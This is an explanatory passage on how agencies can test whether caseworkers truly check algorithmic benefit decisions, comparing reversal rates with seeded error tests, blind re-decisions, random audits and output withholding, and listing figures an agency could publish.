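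Targets for agreement are just as bad. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If this is accurate, low disagreement between the staff and the program would reflect what managers wanted and would be very weak evidence that the predictions were good.

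Managers can manipulate appeal success rates in similar ways. A manager told to lower the rate could do so without preventing any wrong refusals, by rejecting more valid appeals or encouraging people with weak cases to appeal.

Counting reversals can distort reviewers' behaviour even without a target, as logging corrections probably did in Polish job centres. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens thinks organisations can reduce this effect through how they carry out and explain the monitoring. It also suggests giving reviewers feedback on their accuracy, which is more useful to a caseworker than learning that their reversal rate is below average.

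Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), a summary of responses to the draft, also includes the idea of letting reviewers record that they disagree with the algorithm. If caseworkers could do this without cancelling the flag, the agency would learn about doubts that the reversal rate misses. Many recorded doubts but very few reversals would suggest that something was stopping caseworkers from acting.

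Respondents also warned against shifting responsibility to individual reviewers for errors that result from wider choices. Judging individuals on small tests is also unreliable. A caseworker who catches half of all errors on average will, by chance, catch three or fewer out of ten about 17% of the time. An agency that disciplined everyone with such a score would punish many competent people. It would do better to use small tests for training and judge the office on the combined results.

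### Better measures

Four other measures better indicate whether reviewers catch mistakes or merely follow the system. The staff-time estimates are based on 40 minutes for an ordinary review and two hours for a full investigation.

| Measure | What it measures | Approximate cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded error test | Hit rate and false reversal rate on planted files | 267 hours for 400 files, plus preparation | Planted errors may differ from real ones |
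| Independent blind re-decision | How often two reviewers reach the same result | 333 hours for 500 files | Both can make the same mistake |
| Random audit against established facts | Error rate, hit rate and false reversal rate in real cases | 800 hours for 400 files | Slow, and imprecise when errors are rare |
| Randomly withholding the output | How much the output changes decisions | Little extra staff time if reviews take no longer | Does not show which decisions are right |

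A seeded error test needs correct outputs as well as wrong ones, or a caseworker who rejected everything would score perfectly. Suppose an office plants 200 wrong flags and 200 correct ones, and caseworkers cancel 60 of the wrong flags and four of the correct ones. The hit rate is 30% (margin of error about 24% to 37%), and the false reversal rate is 2%. The EDPS recommends recording speed as well as accuracy, and planting anomalies only when this will not impair reviewers' work or affect individuals.

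These tests are limited because an agency can plant only errors it already understands. Caseworkers who have learned to look for overdue wages might catch every planted example and miss a fault that nobody has discovered yet. Staff may also recognise test files, or become unusually alert if planted errors are much more common than real ones. An agency can limit both problems by varying the errors and planting only a few at a time.

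Seeded files can also show directly whether evidence changes the outcome. The agency could prepare two versions of a file that are identical except that the payslip in one shows the January wages were overdue. If caseworkers confirm the flag equally often in both, their approval does not depend on the evidence.

In a blind re-decision, a second person decides the same case without seeing the software's output or the first person's decision. The EDPS already recommends that more than one person independently check decisions with legal effects, and that organisations document how often they disagree. High agreement alone doesn't show that anyone examined the cases, because two caseworkers who each confirmed 95% of flags at random, without opening a file, would agree about 90.5% of the time. Hiding the output from the second caseworker helps, but not if both have the same incomplete file, because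 neither would learn that the wages were overdue.

Random audits are the best measure for decisions that depend on facts. Investigators use employers and payslips, as well as the agency's records, to find out what each family was entitled to. The EDPS gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate for decision logs and says samples should contain different types of outcomes. But reviewing logs alone can miss errors that an investigation would find. In the benefits example, the family's log would show higher wages in January and a caseworker who agreed with the flag, with no sign of a mistake.

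Auditors can estimate all three unknowns in the formula if they sample confirmed outputs as well as reversals. For example, examining all 189 of office B's reversals and a random sample of 200 of its 9,811 confirmed outputs would take 778 hours.

1. They find that 100 of the reversals corrected a wrong output and 89 changed a correct one.
2. They find about 39 errors among the 200 confirmed outputs, or 19.5%, which suggests about 1,913 missed errors in total.
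3. The estimated error rate is 100 plus 1,913, divided by 10,000, or about 20%.
4. The estimated hit rate is 100 divided by 2,013, or about 5%, and the false reversal rate is 89 divided by 7,987, or about 1.1%.

The same audit would be less precise for office A. Investigators would probably find no errors in a sample of 200 confirmed outputs, but that result is compatible with up to about 146 missed errors, so the hit rate could be as low as 38%. The audit would show that office A is much better than office B, but not that it catches 90% of errors. Showing that would require a far larger sample or a seeded error test.

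Some decisions can't be checked against established facts. An investigator can find out when an employer paid someone, but not whether an applicant has leadership qualities. For judgements of this kind, a panel that re-decides the case blind may be the best available standard, although it measures only whether decision-makers agree, not whether they are right.

An agency can measure how strongly reviewers rely on the system by randomly withholding its output. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests regularly giving reviewers a decision to make without the algorithm. An agency could take 1,000 files that the software has flagged, mix them with ordinary files, and show caseworkers the flag in only a random half of the 1,000. If caseworkers stop the payments in 85% of the files with a visible flag and 45% of those with a hidden flag, seeing the flag changes the outcome in at least 40 of every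 100 flagged files.

That would help a court decide whether an agency "draws strongly" on an output, but it would not show that the agency is wrong to do so. If 90% of the flags are right, hiding them makes decisions worse, so the agency should run the test on closed files to avoid harming anyone. If investigators also established the facts in the 1,000 cases, the agency would know whether the flag helps, so the test combines well with an audit.

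### Figures an agency could publish

Even a perfect count of errors would leave out how much each one hurts. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. A reviewer who corrects 90 underpayments of 5 euros and misses ten wrongful evictions has a hit rate of 90% and has prevented very little harm. An agency's figures should therefore include delay and money as well as mistakes. At a minimum, it could publish each year

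- the number of outputs reviewed and the number changed, with changes that helped the person separate from those that did not;
- the share of confirmed outputs and of changed outputs that a random audit found to be wrong, with the sample sizes;
- the hit rate and false reversal rate in seeded error tests, and the kinds of error planted, once the test is over;
- the number of decisions against people, how many they contested and how many of those ended in a different result, with cases that turned on new evidence listed separately;
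- the median and longest time between a wrong decision taking effect and its correction, and the money people went without in the meantime;
- the number of suspected systemic faults that staff reported, and how many received a reasoned reply on time.

If office B reported only the first of these figures, it would show 189 changes in 10,000 cases and look no worse than office A. The second figure would show that about 39 of 200 confirmed outputs were wrong. The agency should publish results by office rather than by caseworker, because individual figures are unreliable and naming people would discourage them from disagreeing with the software.

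The audit and the seeded error test would take about 1,045 staff hours. That adds about 16% to the 6,667 hours caseworkers would need to review 10,000 files at 40 minutes each. At three minutes each, the whole review takes 500 hours, and measuring it takes about twice as long. An agency with reviews that short could start by auditing 50 confirmed files chosen at random. In office B, investigators would probably find nine or ten mistakes among them within 100 hours.
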